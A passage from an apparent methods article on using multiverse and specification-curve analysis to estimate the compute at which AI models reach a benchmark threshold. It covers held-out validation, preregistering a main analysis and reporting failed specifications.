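The specifications in a multiverse may not all answer the same question. Critics of the football study found that the teams' results differed much less once they kept only the analyses that plausibly estimated the same quantity. It is also easy to mix different quantities when analyzing AI trends. METR's 80% time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is about a tenth of its 50% horizon, so including both in one multiverse would add a roughly tenfold spread that has nothing to do with uncertainty.

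Poor specifications can also exaggerate the disagreement, because a multiverse analysis normally gives them the same weight as good ones. Porian's group showed that leaving out the last layer distorts the slope of a scaling law, which is a good reason to drop that option from the example. The six remaining thresholds still span a factor of about 430.

The analyst can also test each specification by refitting it without the largest run and predicting that run's score, which was 30%. Suppose she allows an error of up to 3 percentage points. When fitted to all the smaller runs, the logistic curve predicts 35% or 36%, depending on the compute count, and the straight line predicts 24% with either count. Those four specifications fail and the other eight pass, one of them with an error of exactly 3 points. Among the eight, the highest threshold is about 50 times the lowest, compared with 1,400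 times among all twelve.

With a limit of 1.5 points, only three specifications would pass, all of them power laws, and their thresholds would differ by a factor of less than two. That agreement would be misleading because, if the test has 2,000 questions, even a perfect curve would miss the score by more than 1.5 points about one time in seven. The analyst needs to set the limit before she sees how many specifications it removes.

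The analyst also decides which options to list, which gives her another way to influence the result. Rohrer and colleagues describe a dispute over whether digital technology harms teenagers' well-being. One team ran a specification curve and found only a small association. Another team disagreed with some of its choices, ran its own curve on the same datasets, and found a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being among girls. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses to Explore the Impact of Different Data-Processing and Analysis* (2025) proposes asking a wider group of researchers to suggest the options. For a scaling law, the analyst could ask both people who expect a high threshold and people who expect a low one.

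Readers may also mistake the spread for a probability. In the example, four of the twelve thresholds are below 10²⁵ FLOP, but this doesn't mean the true threshold has a one-in-three chance of being there. If the analyst adds a probit curve, which closely resembles the logistic, she gets four more estimates, all between 3.0 × 10²⁴ and 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The share below 10²⁵ then rises from a third to a half without any new data. Estimates from related specifications rise and fall together, so even a large number of them may contain little independent evidence.

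The full range from 1.2 × 10²⁴ to 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP leaves out the random error in each estimate, so it is not a confidence interval either. It also doesn't account for the possibility that this recipe never reaches 80%, since none of the three curves levels off below that score.

If an analyst includes a curve with a free ceiling, some fits may never reach 80% and others may fail to converge. Dropping these cases would make the remaining thresholds look too consistent and probably too low. Linde and colleagues argue that a multiverse report should list failed analyses, which researchers usually leave out of their papers.

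### A fixed main analysis with a multiverse around it

A multiverse alone leaves the team free to emphasise whichever result it likes, so the team still needs a registered main analysis. Steegen et al. argue that registration doesn't remove the need for a multiverse. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest registering the whole specification curve.

In the example, the team could register the power law with all six runs and the last layer included as its main analysis, and list the other eleven specifications as alternatives. It would also register the held-out test and its 3-point limit. If someone later suggests a reasonable curve not on the list, the team should add it and say when it did so, as *The place of sensitivity in your analysis strategy* recommends. The main analysis stays the same even if an alternative gives a more attractive answer.

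The team would then report a main estimate of 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with an interval for its random error. It would also give the range from the eight specifications that passed the test, 2.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the wider range from all twelve. The full table and the comparison of choices would show that most of the disagreement comes from the choice of curve. Readers with good reason to prefer one curve could look up its thresholds.

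When fitted to all six runs with the last layer included, the logistic curve predicts a score of 65% at 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, the power law 48% and the straight line 40%. One more model at that scale, with about nine times the compute of the largest run, would narrow this range more than any further refitting of the existing six runs.
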